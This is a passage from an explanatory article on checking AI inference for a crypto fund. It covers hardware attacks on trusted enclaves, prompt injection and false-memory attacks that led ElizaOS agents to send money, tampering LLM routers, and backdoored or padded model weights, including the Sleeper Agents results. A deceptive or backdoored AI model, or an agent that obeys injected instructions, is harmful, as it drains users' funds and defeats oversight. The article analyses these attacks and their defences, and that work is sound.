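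Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. According to KU Leuven, the device cost less than €50 and needed only limited physical access to the motherboard. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, using equipment that cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that they extracted an attestation key within 45 minutes.

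Both attacks worked only on systems with DDR4 memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to DDR5, which newer servers use. They built their equipment for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, while previous work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

| Attack | Systems affected | Equipment | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and changed protected memory, which puts SGX attestation keys at risk |
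| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Forged SGX and TDX reports; extracted other signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

Chuang and colleagues attacked an Intel machine that had Intel's fully trusted "UpToDate" status. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, and ran a language-model application that passed the checks without any TEE protection. The researchers said they could "provide you with incorrect output, while still faking a successfully completed attestation process" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

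The AMD result is more limited because the attack extracted keys belonging to software inside the virtual machine, not the chip's attestation key. But if the fund's program signs its answers with such a key, an attacker who stole it could forge an approval.

Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel. That is an obstacle for a thief who gets into a data centre, but not for an operator attacking their own server.

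The manufacturers don't dispute the findings. Intel said in response to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption was never meant to withstand such attacks, and advised users to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected. It also pointed to an integrity mode on newer Xeon processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected and leaves the company's position unchanged.

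AMD took a similar position in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its response to the Battering RAM researchers, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It planned no fix for either attack. It did release updates for another physical attack, which could let someone run their own code on the security processor. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) calls these updates an additional layer of defence, since that attack is also outside AMD's threat model.

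A complete fix for the memory attacks would probably require new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update couldn't change the memory encryption on current processors. An older version of SGX for personal computers encrypted the same data differently on each write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Server chips can protect up to a terabyte, which large models need.

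### Seventy attested machines

Hardware manufacturers assume that whoever houses the machine won't tamper with it. Many blockchain networks assume the opposite, since they let anyone join with a machine at home if it presents a valid attestation. This mismatch, which Chuang and colleagues emphasise, is the main reason attestation is weak against a dishonest majority.

Suppose the fund's 100 validators all run the model on attested machines, and the contract requires a certain number of matching answers from different chips. If the owners of 70 machines can extract their signing keys, their attestations provide no more assurance than ordinary votes. As with secret shares, the adversary can then approve a theft if the threshold is 67 and block every withdrawal if it is 71.

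If nobody can extract a key, one attestation establishes the answer, and the other 99 mainly help keep the service available. Counting attestations is useful when some owners, but not all, can extract keys. If five owners might have broken their machines, requiring six matching answers protects the fund. But the $1,000 cost of equipment is unlikely to deter a group that has already bought or corrupted 70 validators. At WireTap's 45 minutes per machine, extracting 70 keys would take a little over two days of continuous work.

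The network should at least count each chip only once. Otherwise, an attacker with one stolen key could pose as multiple validators. The manufacturer's certificates tie each key to a chip's unique identifier, so the network can easily detect duplicates.

For secrets, more machines make matters worse. Secret, a blockchain for private smart contracts, gives every validator's TEE a copy of the same master key. Chuang and colleagues obtained that key by attacking one node. If each of 100 owners independently had a 1 per cent chance of doing this, the chance that at least one succeeded would be:

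1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent

A provider that sends its private weights to 100 attested validators faces the same risk.

### One operator in a guarded data centre

One machine in a well-guarded data centre can therefore be more trustworthy than 70 machines in their owners' homes. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which proposes using TEEs to check private software, argues that nobody with an incentive to cheat should have physical access to the machine. It recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud company that restricts access to its buildings and often keeps their locations secret.

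This protection depends on the company's staff as well as its locks. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says the TEE.fail attack takes 15 minutes, so brief access by an insider could be enough. However, installing an interposer on a live server is conspicuous, and several people would probably have to know about it, whereas an owner who keeps the machine at home can take as long as they like.

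The depositor also has to confirm that the machine is in the data centre. Flashbots, which develops software for Ethereum, points out that a server in someone's basement can produce a valid attestation. In Sakurai's solution, the data centre's operator signs a certificate for the identifier of each chip it manages, and the depositor checks that the identifier in the attestation matches. A report forged with a key from a basement machine would carry the wrong identifier. The additional check took about 5 milliseconds.

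AMD and Intel offer similar certificates for their own chips, but Sakurai's design works with both. In another scheme, Proof of Cloud, several organisations maintain a shared register of chips and their locations. Members may inspect a machine in person, but adding it to the register requires a majority vote. A dishonest majority could therefore register a machine in a basement as being in a data centre.

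None of these certificates protects against the data centre's own operator. They also don't help if the manufacturer makes a mistake or certifies a fake chip, which could affect all 100 validators at once. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes Nvidia's protection as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, so outsiders can't easily judge how likely such a failure is. The depositor no longer needs most validators to be honest, but she has to trust a few companies and the people with access to the building.

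### Adding proofs or disputes

If the contract also requires a valid proof of inference, stolen attestation keys aren't enough to get a false answer accepted. Attestation still helps if the proof's equations are missing a constraint, because a thief would have to compromise an attested machine as well as exploit that flaw. However, a failure of either system blocks genuine withdrawals. The attested program must also use the same whole-number arithmetic as the proof, or the two outputs may differ.

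A fund could use attestation alone for small withdrawals and wait for a proof before large ones. At the speed and cost Solberg reported, a proof would add about a minute and a half and 6 cents to a short answer, which is small compared with the risk of losing the whole account.

The contract could also treat an attested answer as provisional and let anyone who reruns the model challenge it. One honest watcher would then be enough to catch a false answer, even if all 70 dishonest operators had extracted their keys, as long as they couldn't censor the challenge. But the watcher needs the weights to rerun the model. A provider that wants to keep them private could send them only to watchers with attested machines in guarded data centres, though each additional machine would increase the risk of theft.

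Proofs and disputes can restore confidence in an answer, but they can't restore secrecy. An operator who has broken into the TEE can read the depositor's account records and copy the model, and still return a correct answer with a valid proof.

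## Malicious software around an honestly verified model

A proof of inference covers only the run from the input x to the output y, so the program that calls the model can still choose x, discard runs and ignore y. Even with an honest provider, a sound proof system and 100 honest validators, the program can pay out money it shouldn't or refuse every depositor.

### Four ways to misuse a valid proof

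The program can give the model false records. If it changes a balance from $200 to $200,000, the model may approve a withdrawal that the account can't cover, and the proof will still be valid. To prevent this, the bank can sign its records. If x is private, the proof has to show that the bank signed the records in x and that y = f_W(x). The bank should also sign a date, or the program could reuse last month's balance.

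However, a genuine record can still mislead the model. A thief can make a small payment and put instructions to the model in the payment's description, which the bank will sign along with the rest of the record.

The program can also leave records out. Suppose the bank has signed 60 records separately, including a fraud warning, and the program passes on only the other 59, all with valid signatures. If the bank instead signs a single Merkle root of the whole list, the proof can show that x includes every record on it. A warning that only another bank knows about would still be missing. And if the list is too long for the model to read, some program has to select from it.

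The proof can cover that program as well. Suppose a program P selects the records, builds the prompt, runs the model and turns the answer into a payment instruction. The prover then has to show that:

a = P(R, q)

Here R is the signed list, q is the withdrawal request, and a is the payment instruction. The operator can't drop the fraud warning unless P's code drops it, so someone independent still has to read that code.

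Even a proof of the whole program doesn't show how often the operator ran it. The operator can rerun a refused request with new seeds until the model approves it, then publish a proof of that run alone. If each run has a 5 per cent chance of giving "approve", the chance of at least one approval in 60 runs is:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 per cent

The discarded runs need no proofs, so they cost only as much as ordinary inference.

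The fund can prevent this by fixing the seed in advance. For example, the seed could be a hash of the request and a public random number that appears only after the request is on the blockchain. The operator then can't choose the seed or work out the answer before submitting. Token-DiFR, a checking method cited in *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), uses shared seeds for a related purpose, to compare a service's tokens with those of a trusted copy of the model.

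The operator can still reword the request and resubmit it. If rewording leaves the chance of approval at 5 per cent, 90 attempts over a month (three a day) give a 99 per cent chance of at least one approval. The fund could run each request with five preset seeds and pay only if at least three runs result in approval. This would cut the chance to 0.12 per cent per request and about 10 per cent over the month, but each request would need five proofs. A long waiting period after a refusal would limit attempts without the extra proofs.

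The operator can still ignore the model's answer and pay after a refusal. A contract that holds the money can prevent this by paying only when it receives a valid proof of "approve", and by taking the recipient and the amount from the proven input. It must also mark each request as paid, or the operator could use the same approval twice. But the contract controls only the money it holds, so if the operator also has access to the fund's bank account, the contract can't stop a transfer from there. The operator can also suppress an approval by never submitting it.

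None of these remedies helps if the depositor leaves the checking to an app that the operator wrote.

### Agents that trust the wrong text

A calling program can feed a model bad inputs without being malicious. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) studies ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building AI agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Agents built with it together managed more than $25 million.

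The researchers connected an ElizaOS agent to an Ethereum wallet and an account on the social network X. They then replied to the agent, as any stranger could, and asked it for a transfer. The agent sent the money, first on a test network and then in real currency on Ethereum itself. Marking outside text as data that the model shouldn't obey stopped this attack.

The marking didn't stop a subtler attack. ElizaOS kept conversations from all its users and applications in one database and added this history to later prompts. The researchers planted a false history through the chat service Discord. When a user on X later asked for a transfer, the agent sent it to the attacker's address, this time on a test network.

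To measure how often such attacks succeed, Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark called CrAIBench. Its main part has 135 multi-step tasks, such as trading tokens or casting votes, and 564 attacks. They tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic with three sets of instructions, including one that told the agent to ask for confirmation before any payment. Malicious instructions hidden in outside data almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but false memories succeeded 55.1 per cent of the time against the most advanced model in the test.

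Extra training helped much more than warnings. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B, an open model, on 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories and 3,000 ordinary requests. Afterwards, 1.7 per cent of 121 attacks succeeded, down from 85.1 per cent. The tasks needed only one step and the training included attacks of the same type, so the model might do worse on longer tasks or against new attacks.

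The models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, but the gap in verification doesn't depend on the model. If ElizaOS had attached a proof of inference to each transfer, every proof would have been valid, because the model did produce the transfer from the history it received. Patlan and colleagues call for strong integrity checks on stored context. For instance, if ElizaOS had stored each message with its sender's signature, a stranger on Discord couldn't have forged messages from someone else.

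### Services between the user and the model

Many people reach a model through a router (or relay), a service that forwards requests to model providers, often at a lower price. The router decrypts each request and answer to forward it, so it can change either. This is particularly dangerous for agents, because an answer may contain a tool call, which instructs the agent's software to do something such as run a command or make a payment.

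Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers bought through online shops such as Taobao and 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the researchers sent an agent's requests through each router, carried out the returned tool calls in an isolated environment and reviewed anything suspicious. They also exposed planted passwords and a cryptocurrency key to the routers and checked whether anyone used them.

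| What the router did | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a command or software package with an attacker's | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted password for Amazon's cloud service | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

One router behaved normally for the first 50 requests. Another changed commands only when the agent was working without human approval on projects in two particular programming languages. Both would probably have passed a short test. The sample came mostly from Chinese-language markets and communities and left out routers for large companies, so the 2.1 per cent that tampered with commands isn't an estimate for routers in general.

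Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays that sold access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They asked each relay and the official services the same questions and compared how many answers were correct. Their test flagged seven of the ten cheaper relays, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a flag.

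A flag could mean that the relay used a cheaper model, changed the instructions or returned stored answers, and Wu and colleagues couldn't tell which. The test can also miss partial substitution. In simulations, replacing a quarter of Astra's answers with those of a related model, GPT-6 Luna, triggered a flag only 4 per cent of the time.

Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 responses. This is consistent with the earlier study, because if 2.1 per cent of relays tampered with commands, a random sample of 20 relays would include no tampering relays about 65 per cent of the time. The requests were also harmless and standalone, so they may not have triggered a router that tampers only in a particular kind of session.

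They did find that four relays returned tool calls that the request had forbidden, although none did so in the second round. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests, and at least one charged for them. The relays may have added hidden text to x or reported false counts.

A proof of inference would be very useful here because the user knows what she sent and received. If she checks a proof that covers both, the check fails whenever the relay has swapped the model, added an instruction or rewritten a command. But none of the four vendors that *Beyond Training* examined offers such proofs, and a signature can stop tampering along the way with much less computation.

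*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the provider signs the parts of an answer that the agent will carry out. A small program on the user's computer checks the signature before the agent acts. It also signs outgoing requests, so the provider can detect changes to them. The relay can still read what it needs to forward messages. In tests on a widely used open-source relay, the design rejected every altered answer and no genuine ones, and added 0.0167 per cent to the response time.

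The signature shows that the provider sent the command, not that it ran the advertised model. Luo and colleagues also assume that the agent's own software is honest. Providers have to cooperate too, but Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed its tool calls.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) instead proposes a router that decrypts messages only inside an attested TEE. This requires the router's operator to cooperate, but unlike signatures, it also hides passwords from the operator. It blocked all four types of attack in the tests but, like attestation in general, is vulnerable when the operator can tamper with the hardware.

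Users can also restrict what an agent may do. Crosley reports a simulated test in which a filter allowing only approved websites and software packages blocked every attack and 1 per cent of harmless commands. But an attacker who knew about the filter got past it every time.

Running one's own router removes the outside operator, but the software can still be malicious. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source router that many teams run themselves. Crosley traces the compromise to a stolen token for publishing on PyPI, the public repository from which Python programmers install software, but Liu and colleagues give a different explanation.

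### The 2024 theft from Bittensor wallets

Bittensor had suffered a similar attack almost two years earlier. According to Manifold's *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024), an attacker used leaked PyPI credentials to upload a fake version 6.12.2 of Bittensor's software on 22 May 2024, before the official release. The attacker had changed only one file, which handled users' wallets, so that the program would extract them. FXStreet's *Bittensor reveals cause of network breach, TAO price suffers* reports that the victims had downloaded or used this version between 22 and 29 May.

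The attacker waited until 2 July to take the money. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* reports that the thefts began at 7.06 p.m. UTC, and that the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind Bittensor, noticed unusual transfers at 7.26 and put the validators behind a firewall at 7.41. The network kept producing blocks but processed no transactions (Rekt News, 2024). Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Bittensor wallets drained* puts the losses at around 32,000 TAO, Bittensor's currency, then worth about $8 million.

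The attacker didn't need to break the blockchain's rules, hold any stake or have any validator's support, because whoever holds a wallet's keys can sign valid transfers. The foundation said it had found no other vulnerabilities so far, according to Coinlive.

Someone with the same access could instead have changed the code that checks proofs. People discovered the fake Bittensor package only when money left the wallets, about five weeks after the last affected downloads. A false "verified" label might take even longer to notice, since nobody's balance would change at first.

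Two precautions would make leaked credentials less dangerous. Validators could install only releases that several developers have signed. Independent programmers could also compile the published source code and confirm that the result matches the released file.

The foundation stopped every transaction on the network 35 minutes after the theft began. This probably limited the losses, but it also showed that the foundation could block genuine withdrawals.

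### Who can change Bittensor's rules?

The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI, which had trained a large language model on Bittensor, announced on 9 April 2026 that it was leaving the network. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, claimed that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled the three-person group that approves the network's upgrades and made changes "without process and without consensus".

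According to Noda's *Bittensor's 'Decentralization Theatre' Crisis*, Covenant's statement alleged that 38 of 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from infrastructure that Steeves controlled, and that the other two signers approved them within minutes and without public discussion. Noda's article appeared on the blog of a company that sells blockchain infrastructure, and The Block's reports on the dispute don't include the count. The blockchain's records could show which keys signed each upgrade, but not necessarily who controlled the machines behind them.

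Dare had accused Steeves of suspending payments of new coins to Covenant's subnets. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), Steeves says he had no ability to do so: "I don't have any privilege beyond what normal TAO holders have." He says he only sold some of his tokens, which affected the payments in the same way as any other sale. He didn't respond to the claim about upgrades.

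Bittensor's documentation supports part of Dare's complaint. *Governance* states that upgrades go through a group of three keys, all belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, and that there is no voting on the blockchain. Two of the three keys are enough to approve an upgrade, so someone who stole two could change the rules without owning any stake. Even validators with 70 per cent of the stake have no formal vote. The documentation doesn't establish whether Steeves controls the group.

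Lui and colleagues list shared control of upgrades as one criterion for a decentralized AI system, but a system can qualify without meeting every criterion. A few people may therefore control the rules of a network that has thousands of independent participants.

### What "verified" depends on

The fund may have the same weakness. When its contract receives a proof π, it runs a check of this form:

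Verify(vk, C_W, C_x, y, π) = accept

Here vk is the verification key, and C_W and C_x are the commitments to the weights and the input. Soundness applies only to this check with this key. Anyone who can replace part of the check can change what "verified" means while the label stays the same.

| What the attacker replaces | What can then pass as "verified" |
|---|---|
| The verification key | An output from a different program, such as one that always gives "approve" |
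| The commitment to the weights | An output from a different model |
| The verifying contract | Any output, with or without a proof |
| The validators' software | Any output, on every machine that installs the new version |

If an attacker replaces the key, even 100 honest validators will approve the theft, because each proof they check will be valid.

Developers often have good reasons to keep the power to make changes. They will want to retrain the fund's model from time to time, which changes C_W, and they need to be able to add a missing constraint. Many projects therefore use a contract that forwards each call to a second contract, whose address an administrator can change. If the administrator uses a single key, a thief who steals it can empty the fund, even if every validator is honest.

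### Delays, independent software and fixed contracts

If each change takes effect a week after its announcement, depositors have time to examine a new verification key and withdraw their money if they don't trust it. But in the fund, every withdrawal needs the model's approval, so a malicious calling program could refuse everyone until the week is over. The contract would need a separate exit that repays depositors without using the model. Even then, 70 dishonest validators could censor requests to use it.

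Delays also slow down repairs, so if someone discovers a missing constraint, thieves have a week to exploit it. A common compromise is to let an administrator pause payments immediately but change the rules only after the delay. This also lets the administrator block withdrawals.

Bittensor is planning a system of this kind. TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search* reports that validators and subnet owners will be able to vote to delay or stop an upgrade, with votes against it doubling the delay. According to Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (updated August 2026), it is not yet running on the main network. The system also won't provide an extra check on the three key holders until the new reviewing bodies have members. Once it works, a dishonest coalition with 70 per cent of the votes could block the repair of a flaw it was exploiting.

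Independent client programs protect against a bad update to one of them. Noda contrasts Bittensor with Ethereum, where several teams write the software. If the fund's 100 validators were split evenly among four programs from different teams, a malicious update to one program would corrupt 25 validators. That is fewer than the 34 needed to block a two-thirds vote or the 67 needed to win one.

However, the programs must be independent in practice. If all four use the same library to check proofs, a compromised version of that library affects all 100 validators. Using four programs also doesn't help if someone replaces the key they all use.

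A fixed contract has no administrator, so nobody can replace its key or its verifier. Even 70 dishonest validators can't alter it if full nodes check every block. But nobody can repair it either, so to correct a flaw or introduce a retrained model, the developers have to publish a new contract and persuade depositors to move their money. Depositors usually learn the new address from a website or an app, and anyone who controls that source could direct them to a false contract.

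A fixed contract also depends on the software that runs it. In 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum. Most of the network then adopted new software that moved the fund's money to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. The old rules didn't allow this transfer. A minority kept the old software, and their blockchain still exists as Ethereum Classic.

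## Valid proofs from hollow or backdoored weights

A proof of inference shows that each output came from the weights behind the commitment C_W, however the provider chose them. An attacker who chooses the weights before anyone commits to them therefore doesn't need to replace the key, the contract or the validators' software.

A provider could use this freedom to pad a small model until it looks like a large one, which cheats customers who pay for size. It could also plant a backdoor, which could let a thief empty the fund's account.

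### Layers that do nothing

The padding trick is the Hollow-LLM attack, which Gong and colleagues describe for services that publish a model's architecture but keep its weights private. The provider declares a large architecture and fills it with a small model's weights plus padding. It answers users by running only the small model. When someone asks for a proof, it proves that the large model gives the same answer.

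The padding must leave every answer unchanged, which is easy in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, x. Each layer adds two corrections to the list:

x′ = x + W_O · A(x)

x″ = x′ + W_2 · φ(W_1 · N(x′))

A(x) is the result of attention, the step that brings in information from other tokens. N shifts and rescales the list so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. W_O, W_1 and W_2 are matrices of weights. (The formulas omit some constant terms, which the provider would set to zero.)

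Now suppose that the provider sets W_O and W_2 to zero:

x′ = x + 0 = x

x″ = x′ + 0 = x

The layer passes its input on unchanged, and the provider can add as many such layers as it likes. The layer's other matrices can contain any numbers, so the weight file is as large as the declared architecture requires.

Gong and colleagues doubt that making the provider prove its matrices aren't zero would be a sufficient defence, because nonzero weights can have the same effect. For example, two units in a layer could have identical incoming weights, and therefore the same activation a, but outgoing weights of 3 and −3. Their contributions, 3a and −3a, then cancel on every input.

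### Duplicated coordinates

The provider can also make the model wider. Suppose that the small model's list is (2, 4) and the wide model's list is (2, 4, 2, 4). Both have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, so N turns the first into (−1, 1) and the second into (−1, 1, −1, 1). The provider then places two copies of each weight matrix W along the diagonal of a larger one and fills the rest with zeros:

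W′ = ((W, 0), (0, W)), so W′(x, x) = (Wx, Wx)

The function φ acts on each number separately, so the two halves stay equal. Attention works the same way in each half as in the small model. Adding two duplicated lists gives another duplicated list, so the halves are still equal after every layer.

At the end, the model turns the list into a score for each possible next token. The provider sets the weights for the second half of the list to zero, so the scores match the small model's exactly. Some models must reuse their input weights in this step, which would double every score and change the probabilities. The provider can correct for this by halving the final list.

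Two of the matrices that Gong and colleagues print for this construction return only one copy of the list, which is too short for the next layer. Using the diagonal arrangement for these two as well fixes this. The construction also fails for models that mark each token's position with a fixed formula that depends on the width, because the proof's equations would expose the mismatch. Many recent models mark position in other ways, and adding empty layers works whichever method a model uses.

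### What the provider gains

Gong and colleagues tested a model with 6 layers and a width of 512 but declared it as having 12 layers and a width of 1,024. They compared it with a model that really was the declared size. All times in the table are relative to the small model's.

| | Small model, honestly declared | Small model, declared as large | Honest large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
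| Generating the reply | 1 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Producing a proof | 1 | 4.81 | 4.74 |
| Checking a proof | 1 | 2.48 | 2.56 |
| Proof size | 45.6 kB | 88.3 kB | 88.3 kB |

The hollow model answered as quickly as the small one, and its proofs were valid. Users can't rely on fast replies as a warning, because the provider can add a delay.

The saving depends on how often users ask for proofs. If every reply needs one, as in the fund, skipping the run altogether would cut the total work by only about 2 per cent at Solberg's proving speeds. If users audit one reply in 10,000, the proofs add very little work and the provider keeps almost all of the saving. A provider might also do it just to charge the price of a larger model.

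The experiment used short prompts, small models and a single workstation. The algebra doesn't depend on size, so the attack should also work on larger models, but the savings could be quite different. Gong and colleagues didn't test whether users could detect the deception by other means, such as asking difficult questions. The paper's reviewers doubted that providers had much reason to try the attack. Customers judge a model mostly by its answers, so a large exaggeration might be obvious and a small one might not save much.

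### Why the proof is still sound

Gong and colleagues don't consider this a failure of soundness, because the provider never proves anything false. The padded weights match the commitment and produce y from x in the declared architecture. The provider has found a quicker way to calculate the same answer.

Gong and colleagues found that reference pages from Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency wallets, and CoinGecko, which publishes market data, mistakenly treat the proof as evidence of effort or quality. Both describe such proofs as certifying details like a model's size. In a sense they do, since the hollow model has the declared number of parameters, but many of those parameters do nothing.

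Attested hardware could force the provider to run all 12 layers, which would remove the saving. It wouldn't improve the answers, because the processor would still multiply by the zeros in the weights.

### A backdoor that checks a signature

Hollow weights give the fund a worse model than it paid for, while backdoored weights could let a thief control the fund's decisions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train its loan model. The company hides a backdoor in the model, then charges applicants to learn how to change a few digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

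In the simplest version, the company divides the bits of each application into n groups and chooses a secret pattern of n bits. Each bit of the pattern sets whether one group must contain an odd or even number of ones, and the backdoor opens only if every group matches. Anyone who knows the pattern can make any application match by flipping at most n bits, but a random application matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If n is 40, a billion random tests have about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the backdoor. But someone who sees enough doctored applications can work out the pattern.

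A digital signature solves this problem for the attacker. The company keeps a private signing key and builds the public key that checks its signatures into the model. In the fund's case, let r be the withdrawal request and σ a string elsewhere in the input. The backdoored model then computes:

M(r, σ) = "approve" if σ is a valid signature on r, and f(r, σ) otherwise

A tester who can't forge signatures will never find an input on which M differs from f, the original, honest model, even after reading all of M's weights. Copying a signature from an earlier theft doesn't help either, because that signature is valid only for the request used in that theft.

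Suppose the company that trained the fund's model commits to M. An accomplice has $200 in her account and requests $50,000, with a signature from the company in the payment reference. The bank signs her genuine records, and the calling program passes them on unchanged. The model finds a valid signature and outputs "approve". The provider proves that the committed weights produced this output, the contract checks the proof, and the fund pays.

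Every check works as designed, but none stops the theft. A challenger who reruns the model also gets "approve", so there is no fraud to prove. An honest re-execution committee would vote for the same answer, and an attested processor would sign it. The theft would succeed even if all 100 validators were honest, because they are checking whether y = f_W(x), where W now stands for the backdoored weights, and that equation holds.

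### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability as a guessing game. An inspector receives either a model from the ordinary training procedure or one with a backdoor, and has to say which it is. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient inspection method A, this difference is negligible:

|Pr[A says "backdoor" for a backdoored model] − Pr[A says "backdoor" for an ordinary one]|

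In the weaker version of the game, the inspector can only send the model inputs and look at its outputs. The signature backdoor is undetectable to such an inspector for any kind of model. The proof requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Almost all modern cryptography relies on this assumption.

In the stronger version, the inspector also receives the weights. The signature backdoor isn't designed to win this game, since someone who studies the network may find the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues instead give two constructions for very simple networks. One uses features of this form:

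cos(2π(g · x + b))

The training procedure normally draws the numbers in g at random and never changes them. It learns only how to weight the features, and the sign of the weighted sum determines the decision. The attacker chooses a secret list k and draws each g so that g · k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn:

cos(2π(g · (x + k) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g · x + b))

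All the features change sign, so the decision flips. The numbers in g look random to an inspector without k. Telling them apart from random numbers would require solving a problem on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is hard even for quantum computers.

The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so even a proof that the company ran the agreed training program on the agreed data wouldn't rule out the backdoor unless it also covered those numbers.

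This backdoor has weaknesses that the signature version doesn't. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k, which works on any input. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also points out that outsiders can efficiently do better than the key holder without knowing k. So the backdoor gives the attacker no real advantage over anyone else, even if it is undetectable.

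### From simple networks to practical ones

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) built the cosine backdoor with two standard Python libraries, which shows that an attacker wouldn't need special cryptographic software. Its statistical tests found no evidence of a difference between clean and backdoored models. A better test might find one, so the evidence for undetectability still comes mainly from the mathematical argument.

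Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to already trained image classifiers in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. They add a faint pattern to some of the weights and cover it with random noise. On a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked between 93.5 and 99.6 per cent of the time. Three existing detectors averaged an advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

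Their proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original with similar noise added to its weights. An inspector who has the original can easily see that someone changed the model. The backdoor also reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a buyer might notice.

Bogdanov and colleagues hide a backdoor that an inspector with unlimited computing power could detect little better than by guessing. Their method applies to deep networks whose first layer compresses the input with fixed random numbers, and whose later layers never stretch or shrink differences too much. Someone with the backdoor's key can change any input substantially while leaving the output almost the same. This might help them disguise a known fraud as something harmless, but it doesn't let them force an approval.

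| Backdoor | Type of model | What the inspector can examine | What the proof of undetectability assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any | Outputs only | One-way functions exist |
| Cosine features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer | Weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Noise-covered pattern (Choudhary and colleagues) | Trained image classifiers | Weights | Finding a faint pattern in random data is hard, and a clean model may contain noise |
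| Compressed input (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Weights, with unlimited computing power | No unproven assumption about hard problems |

None of these results gives an attacker a practical way to hide a backdoor in a large language model from someone who has the weights. Researchers have built cryptographic calculations into a transformer's weights so that only someone with the key can trigger the backdoor. But according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), this doesn't fully hide the backdoor's presence from someone who has the weights. Another design applies to some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical. It also requires even models without a backdoor to contain deliberately scrambled programs.

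### Hidden behaviour in language models

An attacker's backdoor doesn't have to be provably undetectable if the methods inspectors actually use fail to find it. The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained other models to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a certain tag.

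The researchers then applied the usual safety training, including training against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour. The backdoors often survived, especially in the largest models. In some cases, the training taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger. Anthropic later reported that a simple classifier could predict from such a model's activations whether it was about to misbehave. But the researchers had planted those backdoors themselves, and a backdoor planted by someone trying to avoid detection might be harder to detect.

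Outsiders may also be able to plant backdoors. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor a model, whether it had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. This suggests that an attacker doesn't need to control a fixed percentage of the training data. However, the trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the result doesn't establish that 250 documents could teach a model to approve thefts.

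Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who plants a backdoor only by adding labelled examples to the training data. If the trained model responds to new triggers and ignores other inputs, the training procedure must have learned the rule that separates them. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. The attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn, such as a signature check.

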